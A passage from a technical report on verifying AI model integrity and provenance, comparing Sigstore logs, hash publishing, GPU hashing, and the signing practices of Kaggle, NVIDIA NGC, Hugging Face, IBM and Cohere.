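Meiklejohn and colleagues argue that the log assures users they have the same version of a model as everyone else, which seems too strong. Rekor records signatures, but a publisher can sign two different folders as "version 1", and both will have valid inclusion proofs. A model hub would need Go's rule of one entry for each version, and someone to check that the rule is followed, before users could draw that conclusion from a signature.

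Sigstore has put Rekor v1, the original log software, into maintenance mode and built version 2 to be cheaper to operate. Version 2 stores the log as tiles, like Go's database, and NVIDIA explains that it starts a new log each year and archives the old one. In *Rekor v2*, Sigstore also promised built-in witnessing. Version 2 became generally available in October 2025, and a November update turned witnessing on, according to Sigstore's *Releases* for the log software.

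Sigstore planned to make version 2 the default, but now says its public service will keep using version 1 by default for the foreseeable future. Version 2 requires changes to the software that signs and checks files. The coming move to signatures that quantum computers cannot break will require further changes, so staying with version 1 may spare users one round of disruption. The decision is understandable, but publishers who accept the default don't get version 2's built-in witnessing, and their users have to rely more on Sigstore's honesty and on outside auditors.

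Sigstore aims to keep the public log available 99.5% of the time, which allows almost 44 hours of downtime a year. Users can still check existing signatures during an outage, but they can't make new ones that use the log. A hub that signed every upload this way would have to delay uploads or publish them unsigned until the service returned.

### Publishing a hash instead

For one famous release, posting the model's hash gives users much of what a signature would, and some programmers think this makes signing unnecessary. Mistral, a French AI company, has released models as magnet links, which identify a download by its hash. Anyone who gets the link from Mistral's own account can be confident of receiving the files that Mistral chose. A single hash can also cover a folder of many files if the publisher hashes the manifest.

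Checking a model's hash works less well over many releases, because users need a new hash each time from a place that the attacker doesn't control. With signatures, they can learn a signer's identity once and use it for every later model. This helps automated systems most, since an administrator can approve a publisher in advance instead of copying a hash for each update.

A hash on a web page also leaves no lasting record. If someone breaks into the page and shows a false hash to a few visitors, the publisher may never find out. Putting the hashes in a public log, as Go does, would address this, but connecting them with a publisher whose identity the hub doesn't control would still require signatures.

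### Claims about training data

Meiklejohn and colleagues presented their case at ICML in July 2025. They doubt that technical measures can prevent most attacks on hubs, since many depend on stolen tokens, malware or deception, which security researchers have failed to stop elsewhere. They aim to detect attacks instead. A signature makes it hard for a publisher to deny having released a model.

Signatures don't cover the training data, which laboratories often keep secret. Meiklejohn and colleagues therefore propose a way for a laboratory to answer questions about individual items without publishing the whole list. For example, a novelist might want to know whether a laboratory trained on her book. The exchange has three steps, where D₁ to Dₙ are the items in the training data.

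1. Before anyone asks, the laboratory calculates a short value, *com* = Commit(D₁, ..., Dₙ), and publishes it. This fixes the list without revealing it.
2. The novelist asks about her book, D. The laboratory calculates Query(D), which gives the answer "included" or "not included" and a proof, *π*.
3. The novelist runs Verify(*com*, D, answer, *π*). This fails if the answer contradicts the list that the laboratory fixed in step 1.

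Cryptographers call this structure a zero-knowledge set. The proofs reveal nothing about the other items, apart from any small leak the design openly allows. One building block is a verifiable random function, the kind of keyed hash that Valsorda's keyserver uses to hide email addresses. Each item can also represent an entire dataset, so a laboratory could show that it had left out a particular dataset.

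The weakness is in step 1, because the laboratory writes the list. It could train on the novel, leave it off the list and still give the novelist a valid proof that the list doesn't contain her book. Only a proof of the training run itself, which is not yet practical for large models, could rule this out. A search for the novelist's own file could also correctly return "not included" if the laboratory had listed a copy of the novel with different spacing.

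The scheme is still useful if a dispute arises later. A laboratory that has published *com* can't quietly change its list after a lawsuit begins, and an investigator who obtains the real training records can compare them with the list.

### How long a check takes

A computer that hashes 2 gigabytes per second needs about 66 seconds to hash a 131-gigabyte model, which is roughly 65 billion parameters at two bytes each. Someone who downloads the model once will hardly notice the delay, but a company that starts new copies whenever demand rises would notice waiting an extra minute each time.

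Ordinary hashing is slow partly because each step needs the result of the one before. The library can instead split a large file into chunks, C₁ to Cₙ, hash them at the same time and then hash the list of results:

H(H(C₁) ‖ H(C₂) ‖ ... ‖ H(Cₙ))

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins one value to the next. Meiklejohn and colleagues used chunks of 1 gigabyte. Their 128-processor server hashed a 48-gigabyte model in 1.7 seconds, but a 262-gigabyte model took 157 seconds, about 90 times as long for five and a half times the data. The server had 240 gigabytes of memory, so it could keep the smaller model in memory but had to read much of the larger one from disk.

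The four largest models in the test were processed at 1.2 to 1.7 gigabytes per second, so 2 gigabytes per second is slightly optimistic for a model read from disk. The extra time is easier for publishers to accept, because hashing a 1-terabyte file on the same server took 13 minutes, compared with 69 minutes to save it.

Two papers from October 2025 describe moving the hashing to the graphics processor (GPU), the chip that usually runs the model. The system in *Sentry* checks the weights after they reach the GPU's memory. It cuts them into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes thousands of blocks at once and combines the results in a Merkle tree. A model's layers are usually scattered, and copying them into one place would double the memory needed, so the best version of the system leaves them where they are and uses a table to find them. For GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters,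 this took 54 megabytes of extra memory instead of 8.6 gigabytes.

This version was between 11 and 269 times as fast as hashing on an ordinary processor. The highest figure is for SHA-3, a hash function that ordinary processors handle slowly. For SHA-256, which many processors have special circuits to compute, the speedup was at most about 30 times on the main test machine and 52 times on a data-centre GPU. The comparison also favours the GPU because the ordinary processor hashed each model in sequence, which took up to 26 seconds for GPT2-XL. Meiklejohn and colleagues hashed a larger model in under a second by splitting the work on a bigger server. GPT2-XL is very small by current standards, so the results may not carry over to a model that fills several GPUs.

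*Sentry* can check training data as well, with a method known as lattice hashing. It hashes each item separately and adds up the results:

LtHash(M₁, ..., Mₖ) = h(M₁) + ... + h(Mₖ) mod *q*

The total doesn't depend on the order of the items, so it stays the same when the training software shuffles the data, as it normally does. Removing one item takes a single subtraction. With images, checking took up 13% of the time needed to load and prepare the data on the GPU, compared with 41% on a CPU.

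A user who checks a model's weights on the GPU still needs the OpenSSF signature for the tokenizer, configuration and chat template, which aren't loaded into GPU memory as weights. Checking these files in the usual way takes almost no time because they are small. The publisher would also have to sign the hashes that *Sentry* calculates, since they differ from the file hashes in an OpenSSF manifest.

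*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) focuses on the time between checking a model's weights and using them. If the CPU checks the weights and then sends them to the GPU, an attacker with access to the machine can change them on the way. The paper's design, written for Intel GPUs, hashes the weights on the GPU that will run the model and processes very large models in pieces.

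They estimate that this cuts the time to check a 100-gigabyte model from minutes to seconds, which is plausible if the data can reach the GPU quickly enough. They also claim a delay of under a millisecond per gigabyte, but that can apply only to data already on the GPU. At the 32 gigabytes per second they give for the connection, moving one gigabyte to the GPU takes about 31 milliseconds, and reading it from disk often takes longer.

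The security benefit also depends on details that are easy to get wrong. The example loader in the paper reads the model file once to hash it and again to load it, so an attacker could swap the file between the two reads. Hardware proof that the check ran untampered will require Intel's TDX Connect, which the paper describes as still to come.

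## Hubs that sign: Kaggle's prototype and NVIDIA's catalogue

OpenSSF's format and library leave each publisher to decide whether to sign, but two hubs have tried making signing part of publishing. Kaggle, Google's platform for sharing models and datasets, hosted a prototype that signed each model in the name of the account that uploaded it. NVIDIA uses its own private key to sign the models it publishes in NGC, its catalogue of software for graphics processors. Neither system requires much extra work from publishers. A valid signature identifies the uploader's account on Kaggle and NVIDIA on NGC.

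### Signing in the uploader's name on Kaggle

In the Kaggle prototype, the publisher uploads a model with the usual tools and the hub handles the signing. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes the parts, which fit together roughly as follows.

1. Kaggle confirms which account the publisher is using and issues an OIDC token for it. If the model belongs to an organisation, Kaggle's access controls decide whether this account may sign for it.
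2. The hub exchanges the token for a short-lived Sigstore certificate.
3. It signs the model and stores the signature beside it.
4. Sigstore's public log records the event.
5. Kaggle checks the signature and shows a "signed" status.

Users who don't want to rely on the status can run a notebook (a page of ready-made code) that Kaggle hosts, or download the model and signature and check them with the `model-signing` library. The notebook is easier, but an intruder who controlled the hub could change the notebook's code so that it always reported success. Checking on the user's own computer avoids that problem.

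Because the hub confirms the identity of its own accounts, users no longer have to find out which identity to expect. Sigstore's *OIDC Usage in Fulcio* explains that when a provider supplies user names, the certificate authority joins each name to the provider's domain, so an account called `alice` at example.com becomes `alice!example.com`. A tool downloading a model from Alice's page could check for that identity automatically and stop if it found another. Organisations would need an extra rule, since several members may sign for the same page. With user names, publishers also don't have to put an email address in a permanent public log.

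Sigstore requires the domain in a certificate to match the identity provider's domain, so an attacker who took over Kaggle's login service could impersonate any Kaggle user but could not get a certificate for an IBM email address. A hub that wants to join Sigstore's public service must also meet the minimum conditions for identity providers in Sigstore's *New IDP Requirements*.

OpenSSF does not make clear where the files are hashed. If the upload tool hashes them on the publisher's computer, a later check of the signature would reveal any change made during the upload. If Kaggle's servers hash them on arrival, the check would miss such a change because the servers sign whatever they received. OpenSSF describes the hub as the party that obtains the certificate and signs, which suggests that the servers do the hashing. Neither arrangement covers changes made before the upload.

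It is unclear whether ordinary Kaggle users ever had this feature. In April 2025, Google (2025) wrote that it planned to build the signing library into hubs' upload systems. In June, Mihai Maruseac, who leads the work at Google, spoke at a conference about the experience of "integrating this solution into Kaggle", according to the talk's summary (Maruseac, 2025). The OpenSSF case study, published in July, states that the partners integrated the format into Kaggle, but it also calls the work an experiment and a "prototyped implementation", and says that authors "could" upload this way. It names no model that Kaggle signed.

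Sigstore's list of supported identity providers doesn't include Kaggle either. This is weak evidence, because the list also leaves out GitLab and Buildkite, which the same document covers further down. But there is no clear public sign that Kaggle signs any uploads by default in 2026. Most likely, engineers built and tested the system in the first half of 2025 but Kaggle did not make it a standard feature, so the system is mainly evidence that a hub can sign uploads this way.

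### NVIDIA's key in the NGC catalogue

NGC is a curated catalogue where NVIDIA and outside software vendors publish models, programs and supporting files. NVIDIA's July 2025 post *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says that all NVIDIA-published models have been signed since March 2025, and that NGC was the first major model hub to offer signing. NVIDIA's *NGC Catalog User Guide* says signing began in April. The certificate users need to verify the signatures is valid from 7 March 2025, which is consistent with either month.

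Unlike Kaggle's prototype, NVIDIA's signing system is clearly in use. *SigLIP 2 object search model* (2026), a page in NVIDIA's catalogue, lists four versions that the company published between March and June 2026, all signed.

NVIDIA signs models in the OpenSSF format just before publishing them. Users then see a "Signed" badge next to the version number, with a note that the item "has not been altered or corrupted since its signing". The note doesn't identify NVIDIA as the signer, so users have to learn that elsewhere.

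Users can also list models from the command line, where "True" in the "Has Signed Version" column means that a model has a signed version, though it may not be the one they want. NVIDIA does not seem to have signed everything retroactively. On the page for *NGC CLI*, the catalogue's command-line tool, version 3.57.2 has a badge but version 3.57.1 and earlier versions do not. If NVIDIA treated models the same way, a company that has stayed on an old version for stability may find no signature to check.

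NVIDIA's pages also differ on which models the policy covers. *Model Signature Verification* says the company signs all models published to NGC, while in the July 2025 post and the user guide, NVIDIA promises signatures only for its own models. The narrower promise is safer to rely on because outside vendors also publish to NGC.

The SigLIP 2 page also lists a "sha256_digest" for each file, but the values have 32 hexadecimal digits and a SHA-256 hash has 64. The length matches MD5, an older hash function for which attackers can make two different files with the same hash. NVIDIA doesn't explain the field on the page. Users should instead rely on the signed manifest, which nobody can edit without breaking the signature.

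### Checking a model from NGC

NVIDIA's instructions have four steps.

1. Install the `model-signing` library from PyPI. NVIDIA recommends comparing the package with a known hash, which helps protect users from a fake library with a similar name.
2. Download the model with NGC's command-line tool, and then its signature with a separate command. The signature arrives as a file named `result.sigstore`.
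3. Download NVIDIA's root certificate from NGC.
4. Run the library on the model's folder:

```
model_signing verify certificate MODEL_FOLDER \
  --signature result.sigstore \
  --certificate_chain cert.pem
```

If everything matches, the library prints "Verification succeeded". The word `certificate` in the command is easy to miss, but without it the library checks for a Sigstore signature and requires a signer's identity. NVIDIA's July 2025 post leaves the word out, so someone who copies its command will probably get an error message. An error is better than a false success, but it is discouraging for someone checking a signature for the first time.

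The procedure is longer for NIM, NVIDIA's ready-made software packages for running models. A NIM package automatically compares the files it downloads with checksums, short values used to detect errors, but it doesn't check the signature. NVIDIA tells users who want to check it to find the 64-character identifier for the configuration they are running, look it up in a file inside the package to get the matching model version, and then follow the steps above.

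This procedure also has a gap: the user downloads a second copy of the model into a new folder and checks the signature on that copy, while NIM runs the copy it fetched itself. If someone altered only NIM's copy after the download, the signature check would still pass. To rule this out, an administrator would have to run the library on the files that NIM loads. The Llama 3.1 model in NVIDIA's July 2025 post also takes up 131 gigabytes, and many people will not download that much data twice to confirm what the badge already indicates.

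### When the certificate comes with the model

The root certificate contains the public key at the top of NVIDIA's signing system. It is named "NVIDIA Model Signing Root CA" and is valid until February 2055. Like all root certificates, it is self-issued, because there is no higher authority to sign it. Users therefore need a trustworthy way to get it. NVIDIA's instructions have them download it from NGC, which also supplies the model and the signature.

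If an intruder takes over NGC's download service, the signature gives first-time users much less protection than users who have already saved NVIDIA's certificate. The intruder can alter a model, sign it with a new key and replace the certificate with a lookalike that has the same name. A first-time user who downloads the model, signature and certificate and runs the check will see "Verification succeeded". The check will fail for a user who runs it with a saved copy of the real certificate.

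Newcomers can better protect themselves by comparing the downloaded certificate with the copy printed in the NVIDIA user guide, which is on a different NVIDIA site. An intruder would then have to break into both sites. Large customers could make this comparison once and install the certificate on all their machines.

An outside organisation can also vouch for the signer. Norway's national library publishes language models, and Nasjonalbiblioteket's *Verify* explains that a Greek certificate authority for universities and research institutions has confirmed the library's identity. An intruder on the library's website could not get a new certificate from that authority without deceiving it or breaking into it. However, the checking script comes from the library's own site, so the intruder could replace it. Users would be safer checking the certificate with software they already have.

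NVIDIA's instructions for models do not involve a public log. Maruseac and colleagues explain that OpenSSF signatures use Sigstore's file format whatever kind of key the publisher chooses, so the file name `result.sigstore` does not imply the use of a log.

NVIDIA takes the same approach with NGC's containers (packaged programs), which it has signed since July 2023. It instructs users of recent versions of the checking tool to add an option that skips the log. NVIDIA may keep internal records of what it signs, but outsiders cannot search them.

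If someone stole NVIDIA's signing key and NVIDIA announced the theft, a public log with reliable dates would let users separate the signatures made before the theft from the thief's. Without such a log, NVIDIA would probably have to sign its models again with a new key and persuade everyone to replace the certificate. Its published steps do not include a check for withdrawn certificates.

NVIDIA uses identity-based signing for another product, aicr, and tells users to check for a certificate tied to its automated jobs on GitHub. The advantage of a private key for NGC is that NVIDIA doesn't depend on an outside service each time it publishes.

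### NVIDIA's signature on Meta's model

NVIDIA illustrates the badge with the catalogue page for Llama 3.1, a language model that Meta trained. NVIDIA signed the model, but a reader could easily conclude that Meta did, because the page has Meta's name in the title and "Signed" below the description.

The check can therefore show that NVIDIA published this folder and that the files have not changed since NVIDIA signed them, but not that Meta released the same files. NVIDIA might have downloaded a bad copy, made a mistake while converting it or deliberately changed something. Users should know that they are relying on NVIDIA, not Meta, to have obtained the model properly and handled it with care. That is often reasonable, and many of NVIDIA's customers already trust it with much more.

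NVIDIA's walk-through for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 suggests that the question matters in practice. It checks a version called `bf16-tool-calling-fix`. `bf16` is a 16-bit number format, and the rest of the name suggests that somebody corrected how the model calls outside programs, perhaps by editing the chat template or a configuration file. If so, the folder is NVIDIA's edition of Llama, and a signature from Meta on the original folder would not match it. The correction may well be an improvement, but users can't tell from the signature what NVIDIA changed.

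Users could answer part of this by comparing each file's hash with Meta's own release. If the weight files match, NVIDIA did not change the weights, and users can focus on the small, human-readable files. If NVIDIA had split the weights into different files or stored them in another format, the hashes would differ even if the weights were identical. Someone would then have to repeat the conversion to check the weights.

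The Coalition for Secure AI treats a signature as a claim by the signer, which is a useful way to think about distributors' signatures. NVIDIA could claim more than "we published this" by signing a statement that names the Meta release it started from, gives the hashes of the original files and lists its own changes. The OpenSSF format already allows such additions. NVIDIA could also keep any signature from Meta beside its own, so that users could check the unchanged files against Meta's manifest.

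The same issue would arise on Kaggle if someone other than Meta uploaded Llama. But the certificate would contain the uploader's account name, so users who looked at it would see that the signature was not from Meta's account. NGC could remove much of the ambiguity by changing the badge to "Signed by NVIDIA".

### Two kinds of hub signing

The table compares the two systems. The Kaggle column describes the prototype, which may never have reached ordinary users.

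| | Kaggle's prototype | NVIDIA's NGC |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the signing power | Kaggle, which can issue a token for any of its accounts and obtain a certificate with it | NVIDIA, which holds the private key |
| Whose name appears | The uploader's Kaggle account | NVIDIA, including on models that other companies trained |
| What is logged | Every signing event, in Sigstore's public log | Nothing in a public log, as far as NVIDIA's instructions show |
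| What the user must trust | Kaggle's account records and access controls, the security of the uploader's login, and Sigstore | NVIDIA's care in choosing and handling models, the safety of its key, and the source of the certificate |
| What the publisher must do | Upload as usual, and ideally watch the log for their account name | NVIDIA signs as part of publishing, and its pages do not clearly promise signatures for outside vendors |

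NGC's approach would not work unchanged on an open hub with millions of publishers. NVIDIA selects the models it signs, so its name on a model is a kind of endorsement. If Hugging Face signed every upload with one company key, the signature would show only that the file had passed through Hugging Face. Someone who got the file from another website could check that it matched the hub's copy, but the signature would not identify the publisher. The uploader's name is more useful than the hub's in this case, provided that the hub's account records are right.

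For a single company's catalogue, however, Kaggle's method would add little beyond the log. NGC customers mostly want to know that NVIDIA released the model, and they have no use for the name of the employee who uploaded it.

### The case for signing every upload

Signing by default is attractive mainly because so few people sign voluntarily. According to Google (2023), publishers traditionally had to protect keys and replace them regularly, set up a way for others to check signatures, and teach users how to check them, and they often leaked the secret keys anyway. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (Kalu, Okorafor and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes key management and the identification of signers as burdens of the older tools. Hub signing relieves publishers of these jobs, so a student with one small model gets the same kind of signature as a large laboratory without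 having to know about signing.

When a hub signs every model, a download tool can also automatically refuse any model without a signature. If only one model in a hundred is signed, the tool can't do this because it would refuse almost everything, so an attacker can avoid the check by removing the signature.

The main objection is that a hub signature is only the hub's statement about which account uploaded a model. Kaggle knows that somebody logged in as `alice`, but it usually doesn't know who Alice is, whether she made the model or whether someone stole her password. Users also still need to know which account is really Meta's, and for that they depend on the hub's access controls or on information from Meta. OpenSSF therefore goes too far when it claims that signing ends the guesswork over whether a model came from "Meta" or from a spoofed account.

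How much this matters depends on what an attacker can reach. If the attacker can change files in the hub's storage but cannot use its login or signing systems, a hub signature works well because the altered model no longer matches it. Users would still have to check the signature themselves, or the hub would have to recheck it regularly, because the page might still show a "signed" status from the day of the upload after the file had changed.

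If the attacker has stolen Alice's upload token, the hub signs the malicious model in her name. Publisher signing could stop this, because the thief would also need the separate key or account that Alice signs with. A hub that signs every upload automatically removes that obstacle. An intruder who controls the hub's login service could get malicious models signed in every publisher's name at once, a risk that the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face made more plausible.

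Under Kaggle's design, these signatures would at least appear in a public log, whereas someone could misuse NVIDIA's key without leaving a public entry. This seems a good reason for any hub that signs by default to use a log, even if it prefers to keep its own key.

A smaller problem with default signing is that malicious models also get the "signed" badge, which users may mistake for a mark of safety. Since a badge on every page doesn't help users choose between models, a hub would do better to display the signer's name and warn about missing or invalid signatures.

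A hub can host both models it has signed itself and models signed by their publishers. Sigstore suggests that a hub check the signature on each incoming model and add its own only if the model has none. Companies that already sign their models, such as IBM, would keep their independent signatures, and everyone else would get the hub's.

However, an attacker could exploit the order of these steps. Someone who has stolen IBM's upload token could delete IBM's signature, alter the model and upload it unsigned. The hub would then sign it, and the page would again show a signed model from IBM's account. To prevent this, the hub would have to keep a record of which publishers sign for themselves and refuse their unsigned uploads. The download tool would need its own record in case an intruder changed the hub's. The two kinds of signature should also look different on the page, so that users notice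 if the hub's signature replaces a publisher's.

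## Hugging Face: commit history, optional signatures and trusted publishers

Hugging Face leaves model signing to publishers but keeps records of uploads. Every repository has a Git history, paying organisations get a private log of administrative actions, and since June 2026 automated jobs can prove their identity when they upload. However, owners can erase their repositories' public history, and outsiders have to trust Hugging Face for most of the other information.

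### How one commit fixes the earlier ones

Git calculates a commit's hash from the files in the repository, the author's name, the date, a short message and the hash of the previous commit. If someone altered an earlier commit, its hash would change, and so would the hash of every commit after it. A user who has written down today's commit hash can therefore detect any change to the history behind it.

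The chain also covers the weights, even though Git doesn't store them, because each pointer file contains the SHA-256 hash of a weight file. Hugging Face's *Storage limits* gives an example from April 2024, when somebody relabelled some of the data inside a file called `model.safetensors`. Shortened, the change to the pointer file looks like this, with a minus sign before the old hash and a plus sign before the new one:

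```
-oid sha256:68d45e23...
+oid sha256:0bb7a168...
 size 440449768
```

The file kept its name and its exact size, so someone who compared only those would have missed the change.

Hugging Face's commit hashes are weaker. They have 40 hexadecimal digits, the length of SHA-1, an older hash function. In 2017, researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. Nobody has publicly shown how to make a file that matches the hash of someone else's file, so the main risk is that a publisher prepares two versions with the same hash in advance. Logging a SHA-256 manifest for each revision would avoid this problem.

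In both a Git commit history and Go's checksum database, a single hash depends on all earlier entries, so changing any of them changes the hash. The `go` command also requires proof that the database's log has only grown since it last checked. But Git lets an owner replace the old history with a new one, and a user who never saw the old history has no earlier hash to compare with the new one.

### What an owner can erase

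Hugging Face offers a "super-squash", which compresses a repository's whole history into one commit. The company warns that this is irreversible and also removes old versions of large files. Owners have ordinary reasons to do it, since old weights take up storage and Hugging Face says its site becomes harder to use once a repository has a few thousand commits. But a publisher who had released a backdoored model could also use it to remove the evidence.

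An employee, meganariley, tried the function on a small public repository, *test-squash*. Its history now consists of one commit, which the site labels "verified". The commit's message shows that the history was squashed, but visitors cannot see what the earlier commits contained.

Owners can also permanently delete a repository, delete its branches and tags, or rename it, as Hugging Face's *Create and manage a repository* explains. After a rename, the hub redirects the old address to the new one, according to a reply in the forum thread *How can I share or mirror existing model I uploaded*. The table shows what outsiders can still see after each action.

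| Owner's action | What remains in public |
|---|---|
| Squash the history | The current files and one new commit |
| Delete a weight file from storage | The pointer file with its hash, unless the owner also rewrites the history |
| Delete a branch or tag | The rest of the repository, without that name |
| Rename the repository | The history under the new name, with a redirect from the old one |
| Delete the repository | Nothing, and the owner can create a new one with the same name |

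An owner can also replace the history with a force push, which overwrites the hub's version with one from their own computer. Hugging Face's documentation doesn't state a rule on force pushes, but its advice on freeing storage implies that owners can rewrite Git history. Users in *Spaces force push getting "Repository storage limit reached"* also discuss force-pushing to Spaces, the hub's small applications.

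In *Will LFS related functionality come to hf_api?*, another forum thread, a Hugging Face employee explains that repositories are meant to keep their history and that squashing is for experienced users. The employee then suggests that people who don't need old versions delete the repository and recreate it, though they would lose everything in it. Hugging Face seems to see the history more as a convenience for the publisher than as evidence for the public.

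With a separate public log, owners could still squash commits and free the same amount of storage, because the log would keep only the hashes of the old revisions.

### Audit logs for paying organisations

Hugging Face's *Audit Logs* describes a record that covers deletions, which is available to organisations on the Team and Enterprise plans and which only their administrators can open. Each entry gives the person, the action, the time and an approximate location. If a model's weights are deleted, an administrator can find out which colleague did it, but someone who downloaded the model can't.

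Hugging Face's list of audit events, which it described as complete in March 2026, includes deleting and moving repositories but not ordinary commits or squashes. Organisations have to look for commits in the Git history. A squash removes the old commits from that history, so it seems to go unrecorded in both places.

Hugging Face doesn't state how long it keeps these entries. RunReveal's *Hugging Face Audit Logs*, a guide to using its log-analysis service, gives a limit of 100,000 events per export. An organisation that generated 1,000 events a day would reach that limit in 100 days, but regular exports would give it a longer record. RunReveal exports entries every five minutes. A copy stored elsewhere would also survive if an intruder deleted entries at Hugging Face. When an action involves an access token, the entry includes the token's last four characters, which helps an investigator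 identify the token a thief used.

Enterprise customers can also pay for Nightwatch, a service that tracks their staff's activity on the hub and sends alerts. The French technology site Clubic describes two examples that Hugging Face has published. In one, an account makes a private dataset public from Singapore eight minutes after logging in from Paris, and an outsider downloads it four minutes later. In the other, somebody uses one token from two suspicious addresses to view 60 private repositories and copy 22 of them. Nightwatch gives the customer some of the functions of a public log monitor, but outsiders can't run a rival service on the same data, and it doesn't warn people who have downloaded the customer's models.

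### Signed commits and the "Verified" badge

Git controls who may upload to a repository, but it accepts whatever author name the uploader types. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* points out that anyone can make a commit under Elon Musk's name. Publishers can choose to prove authorship by signing their commits with GPG, a long-established encryption program.

1. The publisher creates a pair of keys for the email address on their Hugging Face account.
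2. They paste the public key into their account settings.
3. They add `-S` to the command that makes the commit, and GPG signs it with the private key.
4. After the upload, Hugging Face checks the signature against the key in the author's profile and shows a "Verified" badge if it is valid.

Hugging Face labels a commit "Unverified" if its signature fails verification but gives an unsigned commit no label, so an impostor can avoid the warning by not signing. On GitHub, authors can have their unsigned commits flagged, and administrators can block any commit without a valid signature, according to GitHub's *About commit signature verification*. Hugging Face's instructions include neither option.

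A commit's hash depends on every file and every earlier commit, so one signature protects the weights, tokenizer and chat template together, subject to the weakness of SHA-1. Checking the signature with `git verify-commit` requires the signer's public key. GitHub publishes its users' keys at predictable addresses, but Hugging Face had no such feature when a user asked for one in the forum thread *Location of Public GPG Keys*. That user had found that the command's result didn't match the status on the website. Someone from Hugging Face replied that the company had discussed publishing the keys but had no date for it.

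Users must therefore either get the key from the publisher to check a commit themselves or accept the badge. Hugging Face's Python library downloads the files without the signed commit, so people who use it would also have to clone the repository with Git before they could check the commit.

A user in *Allow huggingface noreply email in GPG keys* complains that signing also reduces privacy because publishers must expose a verified email address, whereas GitHub accepts a substitute address that hides the real one.

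The badge is also ambiguous. The site marks both the squashed commit in *test-squash* and a commit by Hugging Face's automated documentation account as verified. A squash runs on Hugging Face's servers, which shouldn't have the user's private key, so the company presumably signs such commits with its own key. The badge would then cover both publisher signing and a kind of hub signing. Hugging Face doesn't explain whose key it uses. GitHub also signs commits that people make on its website, but it publishes the key so that anyone can check the signatures. Hugging Face could do the same and label the two kinds of signature differently.

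Hugging Face publishes no figures on how many people sign their commits. Counting badges wouldn't show how many do, because the total would include commits that publishers didn't sign themselves.

### Uploading from an automated job

Many publishers upload from automated jobs, which used to need a stored, password-like token with permission to write to the hub. Hugging Face's *GitHub Actions* still describes that method. The token works until someone revokes it, and anyone who copies it can use it from anywhere. On 8 June 2026, Hugging Face introduced an alternative in *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026), modelled on trusted publishing on PyPI and on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages.

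Hugging Face's *Trusted Publishers* illustrates the exchange with a fictional company, acme, which keeps its training code on GitHub and its model on Hugging Face.

1. A member of acme with write access to the model's repository registers a trusted publisher. The entry names the GitHub repository and preferably also the branch and the file that defines the job.
2. When the job runs, GitHub gives it a short-lived OIDC token that identifies the job.
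3. The job sends this token to Hugging Face and names the model it wants to update.
4. Hugging Face checks GitHub's signature and compares the job's details with acme's entry. They must match exactly.
5. Hugging Face returns its own token, which lasts one hour and can write only to that model's repository.
6. The job uploads the files. Hugging Face attributes the commit to a system user called `[OIDC]`, with a reference to the service and job that requested access.

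An upload can take longer than an hour. Hugging Face's Python library renews the token automatically, according to its release notes, *pypi huggingface-hub 1.19.0*.

A stolen token is much less useful with trusted publishing because it expires soon and gives access to only one Hugging Face repository. But setting up a trusted publisher doesn't cancel a company's older tokens, so staff still have to find and revoke them. They also need to protect the GitHub repository. If the company registers only the repository's name, a workflow on any branch can publish the model, so Hugging Face recommends specifying the branch and workflow file too.

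Anyone with write access to the model can register another publisher. An intruder who briefly controlled an employee's account might add one and use it to regain access after the employee changed the password. Hugging Face logs these additions, and administrators who can read the log should look for publishers they don't recognise.

Trusted publishing doesn't produce an attestation that users can verify. Hugging Face describes no signed statement that accompanies the model, and the `[OIDC]` label is in the commit history, which the owner can squash. Publishing GitHub's token wouldn't be enough, because the token identifies the job but doesn't contain a hash of the files. An attestation would have to link the job's identity to that hash and carry a signature that outsiders could check.

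The PyPI page for *huggingface_hub*, the Hugging Face library that many people use to download models, lists an attestation for version 2.2.0 from October 2026. The attestation ties the file's hash to the GitHub job that published it, and the page links to an entry in a transparency log. People can therefore check where the library came from, but the hub has no equivalent for the models they download with it.

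A publisher can close part of this gap without waiting for the hub. A GitHub job that uses trusted publishing already has permission to request an identity token, so it can also sign the model folder through Sigstore before uploading it. Users could then check which job signed it. Laboratories train large models on their own clusters and may use GitHub only to release them, so the job's identity would often show who released the model but not where it was trained. Showing where the weights came from would require a separate statement from the training cluster.

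### Cohere and IBM sign for themselves

Some companies already add their own signatures to models on Hugging Face. Cohere announced in *Securing AI supply chains* (October 2025) that it had signed all the Command language models it hosts there. IBM signs its Granite models in the OpenSSF format and publishes instructions for checking the signatures.

IBM's instructions begin with Git. The user copies the repository, makes sure that the real weights have replaced the pointer files, and checks that nothing in the folder has changed. After installing the `model-signing` library, they run its `verify sigstore` command inside the folder with these settings:

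| Setting | What it does |
|---|---|
| `--signature model.sig` | Names the signature file |
| `--ignore-paths`, used once for `.git` and once for `.gitattributes` | Leaves these two paths out of the check |
| `--identity Granite.Preview@ibm.com` | Accepts only this signer |
| `--identity_provider`, followed by the web address of IBM's login service | Requires that this service confirmed the signer |
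| A full stop at the end | Means "this folder" |

The excluded paths are less worrying than they may look. `.git` is Git's database on the user's computer, and its contents vary between copies, so IBM could not have listed them in a manifest. `.gitattributes` specifies which files Git treats as large. Software that runs the model doesn't normally read either one. If an attacker edited `.gitattributes` so that Git left a small pointer file in place of the weights, the check would fail because the pointer file has a different hash.

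IBM's instructions could still trip up a first-time user. They write the address in lower case in the text but with capitals in the command, so copying the command is safest. They also include `git lfs fetch --all`, which downloads every old version of the weights and can take far more data than the current model. Someone who downloads the model without Git may have other extra files in the folder, which would make the check fail.

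An intruder at Hugging Face couldn't change the signing identity on IBM's own website, so a user who checked the signature against it would catch a replaced Granite model. A user who didn't know that IBM signs its models probably wouldn't notice, because the intruder could delete `model.sig` and Hugging Face's own download tools don't require a signature.

The command also doesn't check whether the folder holds the Granite model the user wanted. Suppose a thief with IBM's upload token replaced the newest release with an older one that had a known fault, and included the older release's original signature. The check would pass because IBM did sign that folder. To rule this out, users need to know which revision they should have.

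### Pinning a revision

Users can pin a model by asking for one particular commit hash instead of its name alone:

```
hf download acme/awesome-model --revision COMMIT_HASH
```

Without the last part, they get whatever the main branch contains at that moment. A tag such as `v1.0` is not much safer, because an owner can delete it and reuse its name for a different commit.

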